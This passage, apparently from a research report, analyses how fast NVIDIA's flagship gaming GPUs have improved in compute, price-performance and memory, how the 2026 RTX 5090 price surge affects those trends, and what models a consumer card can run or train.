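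A steady trend plus a one-time jump in 2018 describes the data better. Because only one card predates the jump, estimating both gives the same trend as leaving that card out, which is the 3.1 years in the right-hand column. Extending that trend back to March 2017 gives a TPP of about 1,230, while the actual card from that month had a TPP of 363. By this estimate, tensor cores raised TPP by a one-time factor of 3.4 on top of ordinary growth.

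The right doubling time to use depends on whether another gain as large as the one from tensor cores is likely. For a forecast of a few years with no change in design, 3.1 years is the better guide. Using the five-card figure of 2.0 years means assuming that another such gain will come within about eight years. That could happen, but one example is weak evidence of how often such gains occur.

TPP filters out many, but not all, of the gains that raise advertised speeds. For Blackwell Ultra, Del Sozzo and colleagues give 14,000 trillion operations per second in FP4 and 4,500 trillion in FP8, which works out to a TPP of 56,000 in FP4 and 36,000 in FP8. The decision to make FP4 unusually fast therefore raised the chip's TPP by more than half. If NVIDIA did the same for a gaming card, the TPP series would jump even if no other format got faster.

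With only four or five cards, each one also has a noticeable effect on the result. An analyst who fitted the first four of the five cards in late 2022, just after the RTX 4090 came out, would have found a doubling time of 1.6 years. Adding the RTX 5090, which made only a modest gain, lengthens it to 2.0 years. Replacing the RTX 3090 with the RTX 3090 Ti changes the five-card result only from 2.04 to 2.09 years, but it changes the four-card result from 3.1 to 3.3 years.

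Adding the cheaper cards of each generation would narrow the calculated ranges more than the data justify. Cards in one generation share a design and usually a manufacturing process, so ten of them provide little more information about progress between generations than one does. A regression that treats them as ten independent observations will understate the uncertainty. The same caution applies to the large published samples.

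### The published estimates

| Estimate | Sample | Measure | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 45 chips used for AI, 2010–2023 | FP32, ordinary cores | 2.3 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 NVIDIA data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | FP32, including tensor cores | 1.67 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the same 102 GPUs | FP16, including tensor cores | 1.43 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | the best NVIDIA data-centre GPU of each year | FP16, including tensor cores | 1.32 |
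| Huang's law, 2024 version | 5 NVIDIA designs, 2016–2024 | fastest format, with sparsity | 0.8 |

Epoch AI's 2023 study covered 47 chips used in notable AI experiments, 45 of which had FP32 figures. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch drew 1,000 random samples from this data, refitted the trend to each and took the middle 90% of the resulting doubling times, which ranged from 2.1 to 2.6 years. It also fitted a trend to 1,948 GPUs of all kinds released between 2006 and 2021, using data mostly from Sun and colleagues. The AI chips were faster than the median GPU, but the two groups improved at almost the same rate.

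Epoch AI treated ordinary cores and tensor cores separately. It had tensor FP16 figures for only eight chips and gave no growth rate for them. It counted the switch to tensor cores and shorter number formats as a one-time gain on top of the FP32 trend, equal to between three and nine years of ordinary progress. For gaming cards, the trend and the one-time gain need to be separated in the same way. The study is three years old, so it can't show how fast tensor performance has grown since.

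Del Sozzo and colleagues also fit a straight line to logarithms, but they switch to the tensor-core figure as soon as a GPU has one. They argue that ordinary cores and tensor cores belong in a single series because designers must divide the same chip space between them. They also object that Epoch AI's data gives rarely used devices as much weight as the ones that do most of the world's AI work. They put Epoch AI's growth rates at 36% a year for FP16 and 28% for FP32, compared with 62% and 51% in their own data.

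Their argument about chip area holds as a description of the past. A buyer who needed fast matrix multiplication got the tensor cores' whole gain, and a series that leaves it out omits the largest change of the period. Pooling is riskier for a forecast, because it counts a one-time gain as part of the annual rate. Del Sozzo and colleagues say that 16-bit hardware and then tensor cores raised FP16 performance by roughly an order of magnitude. At 1.43 years per doubling, the 18 years from 2007 to 2025 contain 12.6 doublings. A tenfold gain accounts for 3.3 of them, and the remaining 9.3 would take 1.9 years each. This arithmetic is rough, since a regression can't be divided exactly this way, but it suggests that the one-time gain explains a good part of the difference between the two studies.

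Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, is the claim that GPUs improve at AI much faster than Moore's law would predict. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Huang's law has no fixed rate, and NVIDIA has updated the supporting chart as new chips came out. The 2024 version starts with the P100 of 2016, at 19 trillion operations per second in FP16, and ends with the B200 of 2024, at 20,000 trillion in FP4 with sparsity. That is a thousandfold gain in eight years, or a doubling every 0.8 years. Dally's chart shows the same gain over ten years, or a doubling every 1.0 years.

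Del Sozzo and colleagues criticise the law for mixing formats and for resting on only five designs. The 2024 version is easy to correct for the formats. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four and sparsity for a factor of two, so without them the B200's 20,000 trillion operations per second becomes about 2,500 trillion, and the doubling time rises from 0.8 to 1.1 years. Growth is still fast, mainly because the P100 came out a year before the first tensor cores, so the eight years include the whole speedup they brought.

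Their own FP16 series has a milder form of the same problem, since it uses FP32 speeds for GPUs that came out before 16-bit hardware existed. They argue that those chips had to run 16-bit work at 32-bit speed. That seems fair, so the middle row of the gaming results follows their convention. But their trend therefore also includes one of the limited number of halvings in precision.

Huang's method gives equally large gains for gaming cards. The GTX 1080 Ti performs 11.3 trillion operations per second in FP32, and the RTX 5090 is advertised at 3,352 trillion. That is almost a 300-fold increase, or a doubling every 0.96 years. Measured in TPP, the increase between the same two cards is only 18-fold.

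### Whether data-centre rates apply to gaming cards

Del Sozzo and colleagues left out desktop cards because features for games and displays would have added variation unrelated to computing, and because they expected new designs to appear first in expensive products. Both are good reasons to study data-centre GPUs, but the second is also a reason to doubt that gaming cards keep pace with them.

With the same convention for FP16, the five gaming flagships doubled in computing power every 1.7 years. The 90% range of 1.0 to 5.8 years easily includes the data-centre figure of 1.43, so the full series doesn't settle whether the two growth rates differ. The four cards since 2018 are more informative, because their range of 2.0 to 6.9 years lies wholly above 1.43.

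That comparison is a little unfair, because it removes the tensor-core step from only one side. From the V100 of 2017, the first GPU with tensor cores, to the B200 of 2024, FP16 speed rose 18-fold, from 125 to 2,250 trillion operations per second, doubling about every 1.7 years. Gaming cards took 3.4 years per doubling from their first tensor-core flagship to the latest, so data-centre GPUs have doubled in speed about twice as often even without the step.

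One cause is the design of the streaming multiprocessors. Each one in the V100 does 512 FP16 multiply-accumulates per cycle. NVIDIA raised that to 1,024 in the A100 and 2,048 in the H100, but gaming cards have stayed at 512. NVIDIA's latest data-centre GPUs also combine two chips, whereas the RTX 5090 has one. Price and heat are also causes. The launch price of the best data-centre GPU rose by almost 23% a year between 2007 and 2025, and its power consumption went from 171 watts to 1,100. A gaming card has to work in a home computer, and the RTX 5090, at 575 watts according to HMC Tech, is already demanding.

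The FP32 doubling time of 1.67 years doesn't apply to gaming cards either, because Del Sozzo and colleagues count the tensor cores' TF32 format as FP32. This produces a large jump in 2020 for data-centre GPUs but adds nothing for the RTX 5090, which HMC Tech lists as having the same speed in TF32 as in FP32 on ordinary cores. The gaming cards' doubling time of 2.2 years is very close to Epoch AI's 2.3, which also leaves tensor cores out.

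A regulator who applied the data-centre FP16 rate to gaming cards would expect the flagship's computing power to grow by a factor of 4.3 in three years. At the gaming cards' own rate since 2018, it would grow by a factor of just under two.

### The late next generation

Using any of these rates means assuming that new cards will keep coming. The RTX 5090 has been the flagship since January 2025. Its successor, which the press calls the RTX 60 series, may be a long way off, though the evidence for this is all rumour. TechSpot's *Nvidia and AMD's next gaming GPUs could be delayed until 2028* reported on 16 September 2026 that Kepler_L2, a leaker with a fairly good record, expected nearly all the next gaming cards from both companies in 2028. Kepler_L2 dismissed a rival claim that NVIDIA would launch in the first half of 2027. Five days later another well-known leaker, Kopite7kimi, pushed back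 an earlier prediction from the second half of 2027 to 2028.

NVIDIA has said little in public about its next gaming cards. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 60 "Rubin" Plans Reportedly Take Shape*, from 1 December, reports that Kopite7kimi now sees reason for optimism because there are "some schedules", but gives no date. Leakers disagree on whether the cards will arrive in late 2027 or 2028. Kepler_L2 still expects an AMD chip in 2027, the one exception to the delay, but it would compete with the RTX 5080, so it wouldn't set a new record.

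TechSpot's *Another major GPU leaker says Nvidia's RTX 6000 series may not arrive* puts the average gap between generations at about 26 months. A launch in the second half of 2028 would make the current gap 41 to 47 months. The five flagships above came out an average of 24 months apart only because the GTX 1080 Ti arrived ten months into its generation.

To keep up with a given growth rate, the next flagship must improve on the RTX 5090 by a factor of 2^(gap / doubling time), so a longer gap requires a larger gain. Each row shows the required gain in its own measure, such as FP32 speed in the FP32 rows.

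| Growth rate (doubling time in years) | March 2027, 26 months | January 2028, 36 months | December 2028, 47 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPP, four cards since 2018 (3.08) | 1.6× | 2.0× | 2.4× |
| Epoch AI, FP32 (2.3) | 1.9× | 2.5× | 3.3× |
| TPP, all five cards (2.04) | 2.1× | 2.8× | 3.8× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP32 (1.67) | 2.5× | 3.5× | 5.1× |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, FP16 (1.43) | 2.9× | 4.3× | 6.7× |
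| Huang's law, mixed formats (0.8) | 6.5× | 13× | 30× |

Since NVIDIA introduced tensor cores, its largest gain in TPP from one flagship to the next has been the RTX 4090's 2.3×, which came from 56% more streaming multiprocessors and a 49% faster clock. A card launched in December 2028 would need slightly more than that to maintain the slowest rate in the table. To match the five-card rate, it would need a gain that NVIDIA has exceeded only once in this series, when it added tensor cores. Leakers expect the new gaming cards to use the Rubin design, whose data-centre version is almost 80% faster than the B200 in dense 16-bit formats. A gaming card with the same improvement would keep up with the slowest rate if it launched in March 2027, but not in 2028.

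Returning to the fitted lines would take even more, because the RTX 5090 is already below both. In December 2028 the four-card line reaches a TPP of about 17,400 and the five-card line about 34,500, a twofold difference between two fits to the same short series.

The delay is better evidence about memory and profits than about what NVIDIA's engineers can do. TechSpot attributes it to a shortage of memory chips and to suppliers prioritizing AI, and mentions reports that NVIDIA may have improved versions of its current cards ready but is holding them back because their memory is too expensive. An unusually late generation could therefore bring either an unusually large gain or an ordinary one.

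A regression on release dates ignores the time since the last launch. The fit in December 2026 is identical to the fit in January 2025, although buyers have had no faster card for 22 months. Measuring growth to the present using the best card on sale counts that time but makes growth look too slow. This method gives a doubling time of 4.4 years from the RTX 2080 Ti's launch to December 2026, partly because the period starts on a launch day and ends between launches. Launch-to-launch comparisons avoid that distortion. If the next flagship comes out in December 2028 with a gain like the RTX 5090's, the doubling time since 2018 will lengthen from 3.4 to 4.6 years. With a gain like the RTX 4090's, it will be 3.3 years.

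## How to bring price into the measurement

NVIDIA's flagship gaming card had 18 times as much TPP in 2025 as in 2017. Its launch price also rose, from $699 for the GTX 1080 Ti to $1,999 for the RTX 5090, so TPP per dollar increased only about 6.5-fold. By November 2026 the RTX 5090's shop price had more than tripled, which cancelled most of that gain.

Price enters a growth rate by subtraction, because dividing by price means subtracting on a logarithmic scale:

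doublings of price-performance per year = doublings of performance per year − doublings of price per year

For the five flagships since 2017, TPP grew by 0.49 doublings per year and price by 0.17, so price-performance grew by 0.32 doublings per year. At that rate it doubled every 3.1 years, while TPP alone doubled every 2.0 years.

### Five flagships at their launch prices

The table divides each flagship's TPP by NVIDIA's US launch price. The last two columns convert the prices to January 2025 dollars using the US consumer price index.

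| Card | Launch price | TPP per dollar | Price in 2025 dollars | TPP per 2025 dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | $699 | 0.52 | $910 | 0.40 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | $1,199 | 1.52 | $1,510 | 1.21 |
| RTX 3090 | $1,499 | 1.52 | $1,830 | 1.24 |
| RTX 4090 | $1,599 | 3.31 | $1,700 | 3.10 |
| RTX 5090 | $1,999 | 3.35 | $2,000 | 3.35 |

The RTX 2080 Ti had two launch prices. NVIDIA advertised the card at $999 and up but charged $1,199 for its own version, which ran at a higher clock speed. The TPP of 1,821 is for the faster version, so it has to be paired with the higher price. Using $999 would overstate the card's performance per dollar by 20%.

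Nearly all the progress in TPP per dollar came in two jumps. The figure almost tripled when NVIDIA added tensor cores in 2018 and more than doubled with the RTX 4090 in 2022. The RTX 3090 and RTX 5090 were faster than the cards before them, but their launch prices rose by almost the same proportion.

The trend is very uncertain because it rests on five points that move like this. The 90% range for the doubling time runs from 1.9 to 8 years. If the GTX 1080 Ti is left out, which removes the jump from tensor cores, the doubling time is 4.7 years and the range runs from 2.3 years to no growth.

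### What each choice of price does to the result

US consumer prices rose about 30% between March 2017 and January 2025. Converting prices to constant dollars shortens the five-card doubling time from 3.1 to 2.7 years and the four-card one from 4.7 to 3.7 years. Constant dollars are better for asking whether computing has become cheaper relative to other things, while nominal dollars suit a buyer with a fixed budget.

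**Launch or street price.** The launch price is a recommendation that retailers can ignore, so it can be far from what buyers pay. It still suits a long trend, because it is easy to look up years later and is defined the same way for every generation. A street price has to be defined, for example as the minimum or the median. TechSpot (2026) records the cheapest card in stock, which was $3,980 for a US RTX 5090 in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US* gives a median of $4,299 for June. Most buyers probably pay more than the minimum, since it often applies to one basic model at one shop.

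**Purchase or rental.** Comparing a purchase price with an hourly rent requires dividing the purchase price by the hours of use. An RTX 5090 bought for $6,599 and used for three years costs 25 cents an hour if it runs continuously, or 75 cents if it runs eight hours a day. Rent also covers electricity, the rest of the machine and the provider's profit, and it can rise in a shortage even though the owner paid no more for the hardware. Purchase prices are therefore a cleaner measure of hardware progress, while rents matter more to someone who needs a thousand GPUs for a month.

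**Card alone or whole system.** Running an RTX 5090 at its full 575 watts for three years costs about $2,720 in electricity, assuming 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is more than the card's launch price. Between launch and November 2026, the card's price rose 3.3-fold, but the combined price of the card and this electricity doubled. Including the rest of the computer makes the increase smaller still. Counting electricity also makes progress since the GTX 1080 Ti look slightly faster, because that card drew 250 watts but had only an eighteenth of the RTX 5090's TPP. With three years of electricity included, TPP per dollar at launch rose 7.4-fold between the two cards, instead of 6.5-fold. Electricity makes little difference for someone who uses the card a few hours a week.

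### Price-performance before 2021

A much larger sample gives a steadier result. In 2022 Epoch AI merged two datasets to cover 470 NVIDIA, AMD and Intel GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, and fitted trends to their FP32 speed per dollar. It did the same for smaller groups, including one for FP16.

| Sample | GPUs | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar, years (95% interval) | Doubling time of FLOP/s, years |
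|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 (2.24–2.72) | 2.31 |
| Used in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 (1.54–3.13) | 2.00 |
| Top GPUs | 57 | 2.95 (2.54–3.52) | 2.69 |
| All with FP16 figures | 91 | 2.30 (1.69–3.62) | 2.91 |

The top GPUs are those that offered the most FLOP/s per dollar in a given month. Their price-performance grew more slowly than the full sample's, and the difference is statistically significant. Price-performance grew faster for machine-learning GPUs than for the full sample, but that difference is not statistically significant, and the researchers suspected that part of the faster growth came from laboratories moving to better cards over time. Their best general estimate of the doubling time was about 2.5 years, and they considered anything below 2 or above 3 implausible.

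Price hardly changed the result in this sample. The gap between doubling times of 2.31 and 2.46 years corresponds to prices rising by about 2% a year. The launch prices of the five gaming flagships rose by about 12% a year, so dividing by price slows their growth much more. Applying the small correction from the 2022 study to flagships would overestimate their progress per dollar.

The study replaced earlier GPU estimates that put the doubling time of FP32 speed per dollar anywhere from 1.5 to 4.4 years. One earlier estimate for FP16, 1.8 years, rested on nine data points. But the study's own figure of 2.5 years is based on FP32 speed, which leaves out tensor cores, and its data stop before the RTX 4090. The figure is useful as history and as a check on newer estimates, but of little use for estimating what AI computing costs now.

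### Data-centre chips since 2023

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate uses a better measure, TPP, and gives more weight to chips that sold in larger numbers, whereas the 2022 study counted every model equally. For each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the researchers divided the total TPP of all the AI chips sold by the money spent on them. The sample covers 24 chips from NVIDIA, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon.

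TPP per dollar grew by 49% a year (90% interval 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch used the purchase price of the chip or module alone, in constant 2025 dollars. In nominal dollars, growth was 45% a year.

TPP per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went to the H100 and the closely related H200. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. In Epoch's model, the H100's price fell only from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, so very little of the improvement came from older chips getting cheaper.

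Part of the jump also reflects the unusually fast FP4 mode of Blackwell Ultra, the design used in the GB300. Epoch rates this chip at about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100. That corresponds to a TPP of about 60,000, which the chip reaches only in FP4. Refitting Epoch's quarterly figures with the chip's FP8 value, which is a third lower, still gives fast growth of about 40% a year, a doubling time of two years. But a buyer who has no use for FP4 got noticeably less from the new generation than the headline rate suggests.

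Other features of the data also limit what we can conclude from the 49% figure. Google and Amazon have their chips made for them, so Epoch uses what the companies pay their manufacturing partners as the price, which makes those chips look cheaper than they would to an outside customer. Each chip except the H100 and H200 has a single price for the whole period, so the method can't detect later discounts or shortages. The series also ends just before 2026, when memory became a serious problem for graphics cards.

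At the end of 2025, the average dollar spent on data-centre chips bought about 1.4 TPP. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 provided 3.35 TPP per dollar, or 2.4 times as much, but this advantage disappears once the card costs about $4,800. The card also has far less memory and no fast link to other cards.

### The price rise of 2026

The cheapest RTX 5090 in the United States cost $2,250 in September 2025, not far above its launch price. A year later it cost $4,999, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Within two weeks the shops' own stock was almost gone, and third-party sellers on Newegg and Amazon were asking roughly $6,400 to $9,500. Some of those sellers had poor ratings, so their prices are weak evidence of what buyers paid.

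Prices of other cards rose too. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), a 2 November update based on the cheapest available cards in ten countries, found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months. Some prices had been slowly falling just before that. In the United States, the price of the RTX 5080, the next card below the flagship, fell from $1,400 to $1,250 between February and July, then jumped to $1,550 in August.

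Graphics card prices normally fall as a generation ages, but they have been rising. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, blames the lack of sale discounts and the rising cost of video memory. AI data centres are buying enormous quantities of memory, and according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU price tracking 2026* (2026), NVIDIA reportedly allocates the memory it can get to the products that earn the most per gigabyte. If so, gaming cards compete for memory with NVIDIA's own AI products.

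TechSpot's August figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the rise in card prices is due to memory. Two NVIDIA cards with 16 gigabytes cost about $300 more than at launch, one with 12 gigabytes cost $250 more, and two with 8 gigabytes cost $120 to $150 more. These increases work out to between $15 and $21 per gigabyte. At the same rate, the RTX 5090's 32 gigabytes would add $480 to $670. The card's price had risen by $2,900, so memory accounts for less than a quarter of the increase. Memory also doesn't fully explain the $550 increase for the RTX 5080, which has 16 gigabytes.

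Scarcity and demand from people who want the flagship for AI probably explain most of the rest. TechSpot attributes the card's price largely to its AI performance and 32 gigabytes of memory, and says it is now hard to call it a gaming card. In November the site also mentioned reports of "constrained" supply. Leong (2026), in *GeForce RTX 50 GPUs Tipped For Big Price Hikes This Month*, wrote that demand had completely outstripped supply, and cited supply-chain reports of further price increases of up to about $500 on some versions of the RTX 5090.

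### The RTX 5090 at its late-2026 price

The card's TPP is still 6,704, so every change in this table comes from the price. Apart from the launch price, each figure is for the cheapest card available in the United States.

| Date | RTX 5090 price | TPP per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 (launch) | $1,999 | 3.35 |
| September 2025 | $2,250 | 2.98 |
| February 2026 | $3,500 | 1.92 |
| July 2026 | $3,980 | 1.68 |
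| August 2026 | $4,900 | 1.37 |
| 1 September 2026 | $4,999 | 1.34 |
| 15 November 2026 (Newegg) | $6,599 | 1.02 |

The RTX 3090 offered 1.52 TPP per dollar at launch in 2020. The RTX 5090 offers less than that when it costs more than about $4,410, a price it passed between July and August 2026. By mid-November it offered a third less TPP per dollar than the RTX 3090 had at launch.

Adjusting for inflation changes the date of the crossing. In constant dollars, assuming 3% inflation a year since January 2025, the RTX 5090 was still about 13% better value in September than the RTX 3090 at launch, but about 14% worse in November. The comparison is slightly unfair to the RTX 5090 because it uses that card's street price but the RTX 3090's launch price of $1,499, and the RTX 3090 often sold for more than that during the shortage after its release.

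These figures are provisional, and the RTX 5090's price may already be falling. The headline of PlayGround.ru's *GeForce RTX 5090 подешевела почти на 15% за месяц* reports a drop of almost 15% in a month. A drop of that size from the November price would put the card at about $5,600, or 1.2 TPP per dollar. It would still offer less TPP per dollar than the RTX 3090 in nominal terms, and roughly the same after adjusting for inflation.

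The flagship RTX 5090 is also the worst case for price. NVIDIA advertises the RTX 5080 at 1,801 AI TOPS, or a TPP of about 3,600. At August's price of $1,550, it offered 2.3 TPP per dollar, 70% more than the RTX 5090 did that month. The RTX 5080 has half the memory, so it can't replace the flagship for every AI task, but buyers whose programs fit on it faced a much smaller price rise.

### Declining costs over a decade and over a year

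Even at the November price, the RTX 5090 offers about twice as much TPP per dollar as the GTX 1080 Ti did in March 2017, or 2.7 times as much in constant dollars. Computing on flagship gaming cards has therefore become cheaper over nearly ten years whichever price one uses, but the rate depends on the price. TPP per dollar doubles every 3.1 years at launch prices, but only once in almost ten years if the series ends at the November street price. All of that latter gain came with the introduction of tensor cores. At the November price, TPP per dollar is a third lower than it was when the RTX 2080 Ti launched in 2018.

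The claim of "declining compute costs" can be false over a single year. At launch prices, computing power per dollar has risen by about 25% a year. Between September 2025 and September 2026, the RTX 5090's price rose by 122%, which cancels about three and a half years of gains at that rate. No new flagship came out to offset the increase, and the next generation may be delayed until 2028, so the figures may depend mainly on price changes for existing cards for some time.

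A price rise is easier to reverse than a technical gain, though. If memory becomes plentiful again, the RTX 5090 could offer as much computing power per dollar as it did at launch, without any change to the chip. The price rise mainly limits new purchases, so it slows the spread of fast hardware but doesn't take computing power away from people who already own the card.

For a forecast of several years, launch prices in constant dollars are a more stable guide than street prices, which are useful for checking whether anyone can buy a card at its launch price. If the next flagship has 2.3 times the TPP of the RTX 5090, the same gain the RTX 4090 made over its predecessor, it can cost up to about $4,600 and still match the RTX 5090's TPP per dollar at launch.

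## What a consumer card can run and train in practice

Few AI programs on a gaming card get near its rated speed. The model has to fit in the card's memory, and memory bandwidth then limits how fast it generates text. The links between cards limit how well a group of them can train a larger model.

### A 30-billion-parameter model on a 32 GB card

In 16-bit form each parameter takes two bytes, so the weights of a model with 30 billion parameters take 60 gigabytes. In 4-bit form they take about 16 gigabytes, based on Epoch AI's average of 0.54 bytes per parameter for 4-bit models, which is slightly more than the half byte that four bits occupy.

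The card also needs memory for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token the model has read or written so that the model doesn't have to recalculate them. The table uses Epoch AI's allowances for the software that runs the model and for a cache covering 8,000 tokens of text.

| Gigabytes needed | 16-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 60.0 | 16.2 |
| Key-value cache | 7.1 | 7.1 |
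| Software and other overhead | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Total | 69.2 | 25.4 |

The 4-bit model fits on an RTX 5090 with more than 6 gigabytes to spare, while the 16-bit one would need three cards. On the same assumptions, the largest 4-bit model that fits has about 40 billion parameters on the RTX 5090 and 27 billion on the 24-gigabyte RTX 4090.

These limits are too high when the text is long. Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, can average 20,000 tokens per answer. Epoch AI estimates that at this length the cache would grow to about 16 gigabytes, and the 4-bit model would no longer fit on the card.

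### Why writing text leaves most of the chip idle

A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read all the weights the model uses. The RTX 5090 reads 1,790 gigabytes per second, so it can read 16.2 gigabytes of weights about 110 times a second, which limits it to about 110 tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 60 billion operations for 30 billion parameters. At 110 tokens a second, that comes to 6.6 trillion operations per second, about 3% of the card's rated speed for 16-bit training and 0.4% of its dense FP4 rating.

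A company that serves many users can use its chips more efficiently, because it can apply each weight to dozens of requests before loading the next. Processing a long prompt is also efficient, since the chip handles many tokens together. Someone chatting with a model at home gets little of this benefit.

Many recent models instead read fewer weights for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of the model's many blocks of weights. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) reports that Apple's M4 Max laptop chip generates 8 to 12 tokens a second with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model in 4-bit form, and 40 to 60 with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The second model is faster because it uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token. All 117 billion must still be in memory, so this design reduces the bandwidth a model needs but not the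 memory capacity.

Storing fewer bits per parameter makes a model smaller and faster but lowers its quality somewhat. In *A 27B for your 12 GB card. It lost one field* (2026), Bartlett tested a 27-billion-parameter model that its developer had compressed to 7.2 gigabytes, or about 2 bits per parameter. It generated text 1.8 times as fast as the 4-bit version, close to the twofold gain that its size would predict. But it got 12 of 47 items right on a test of sorting requests, compared with 19 for the 4-bit version. NVIDIA designed the 74-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 Bolt for small cards from the start. In Bartlett's *A 74B model at 128K, on one used 3090* (2026), it runs at about 90 tokens a second on a card from 2020, with room for 128,000 tokens of text.

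Weights that don't fit on the card can stay in the computer's main memory. Local Model Watch's *DeepSeek-V4.1-FlashをRTX 4090 1枚で実行* (2026) describes a test in which Axel Labs ran a 748-billion-parameter model this way with a single RTX 4090. Even at 4 bits each, the weights would take about 375 gigabytes, more than 15 times the card's memory. The machine therefore needs an unusually large amount of main memory, which is much slower than the card's own. Software can also slow models down, and Tom's Hardware's *Benchmarking Qwen 3.8 27B on RTX 5090 and beyond* attributes severe bottlenecks to the programs that run them.

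### Memory has grown more slowly than arithmetic

In its 2023 study of AI chips, Epoch AI found that memory capacity and bandwidth doubled about every four years, while FP32 speed doubled every 2.3 years. Among all GPUs, capacity doubled every 3.0 years and bandwidth every 3.6. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a wider gap in NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, where FP16 speed doubled every 1.43 years and memory capacity and bandwidth every 3.3 to 3.4 years. The cards in their sample with GDDR, the type of memory that gaming cards use, improved more slowly than those with high-bandwidth memory. Their GDDR figures work out to annual growth of about 18% in capacity and 13% in bandwidth.

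NVIDIA's specifications for the five gaming flagships show the same lag:

| Card | TPP | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTX 1080 Ti | 363 | 11 | 484 |
| RTX 2080 Ti | 1,821 | 11 | 616 |
| RTX 3090 | 2,277 | 24 | 936 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 24 | 1,008 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 32 | 1,790 |

From the first card to the last, TPP grew 18-fold, bandwidth 3.7-fold and memory 2.9-fold. TPP grew faster mostly because tensor cores were introduced. Since the RTX 2080 Ti, TPP has grown 3.7-fold, while bandwidth and memory have each grown 2.9-fold.

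TPP is a poor guide to how well a particular card runs language models. The RTX 4090 had 2.3 times the TPP of the RTX 3090 but only 8% more bandwidth and the same amount of memory, so it could hold the same models and generate text only slightly faster. The RTX 5090 was a bigger step for local text generation because it had 78% more bandwidth and a third more memory than the RTX 4090, even though its 27% gain in TPP was one of the smallest.

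### How far a gaming card lags behind the best models

In August 2025 Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated how long it takes for a single gaming card to run a model as good as the best in the world. They looked for the best open-weight models (models that anyone can download) that would fit on the flagship card of the time. They set the limit at 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090, with 4-bit weights. For each of four benchmarks, they fitted one trend line to the top small models and another to the top models of any size, then measured the average time between the lines.

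| Benchmark | What it measures | Average lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | Difficult science questions | 7.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge and reasoning in many subjects | 7.3 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | A composite that includes the two tests above | 6.3 |
| LM Arena | Users' preferences between models' answers | 12.4 |

Epoch AI put the lag at 6 to 12 months. For example, in July 2025 the 32-billion-parameter EXAONE 4.0 scored 74% on GPQA-Diamond, about the same as OpenAI's o1 had scored in December 2024.

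The three shorter lags are not independent, because the composite index includes the other two tests. Epoch AI warns that developers of small open models are more likely to tune them to specific benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits that warning, because users there ask their own questions instead of a fixed set. But the small models were catching up on that measure, gaining 125 points a year while the best models gained 80.

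As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed no direct update to the study. Newer work covers open models of any size, including many far too large for a gaming card. Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general capability index. In October, the gap in cybersecurity was six to seven months. A model that fits on a gaming card can't beat the best open model of any size, so these figures are minimum lags for gaming cards on the same measures. A lag of 6 to 12 months still looks plausible, but it needs to be measured again.

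### Better models or better cards

With Epoch AI's data, we can separate the effect of better models from that of more memory. In October 2023, the first small model in the data with a GPQA-Diamond score got 18%, which is worse than guessing on a test with four choices. By April 2025, the 15-billion-parameter Phi 4 Reasoning Plus scored 68.9%, and it fits easily on an RTX 4090 or even the RTX 3090 of 2020. The best model that needed the RTX 5090's extra memory, EXAONE 4.0, scored 74%. So 51 points of the 56-point gain required no new card. The larger memory accounts for at most the other five, some of which may be due to EXAONE 4.0 coming out two and a half months later.

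The laptop comparison shows a similar result over a later period. Between May 2024 and May 2026, the most expensive MacBook Pro stayed at 128 gigabytes of memory, while the score of the best open model it could run rose from 10 to 47 on the Artificial Analysis index. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* calls this a doubling of intelligence every 10.7 months, but a score of 40 on such an index doesn't mean twice the intelligence of a score of 20. The scores also come from full-precision versions of the models, and 4-bit copies typically lose one to three points.

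Qwen3.6 27B, released in April 2026, scored 46 in that comparison, one point below the best model. Its 4-bit weights take only 15 gigabytes, so it fits on a gaming card such as the RTX 3090.

Better hardware contributed to these gains too, but mostly in data centres. Epoch AI found that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Developers use more computing power to train each small model, and everyone who downloads it benefits without buying a new card. Limiting the performance of gaming cards would therefore do little to slow improvement in the models those cards can run.

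### What the links between cards cost

Training a model takes far more memory than running it. A common setup stores about 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimizer state. A model with 30 billion parameters therefore needs about 480 gigabytes, the entire memory of 15 RTX 5090s, plus more for intermediate results.

Those cards have to exchange data constantly. In the simplest arrangement, every group of cards holds a full copy of the model, trains on different text and averages its corrections with the other groups after each step. In 16-bit form, the corrections for this model take up 60 gigabytes, and with the usual method each group sends about twice that. Sending 120 gigabytes takes about a quarter of a second over the NVLink connection of an H100, and at best about two seconds over PCIe 5.0, the expansion-slot standard that the RTX 5090 uses. Over a home internet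 connection at 200 megabits per second, it takes 80 minutes.

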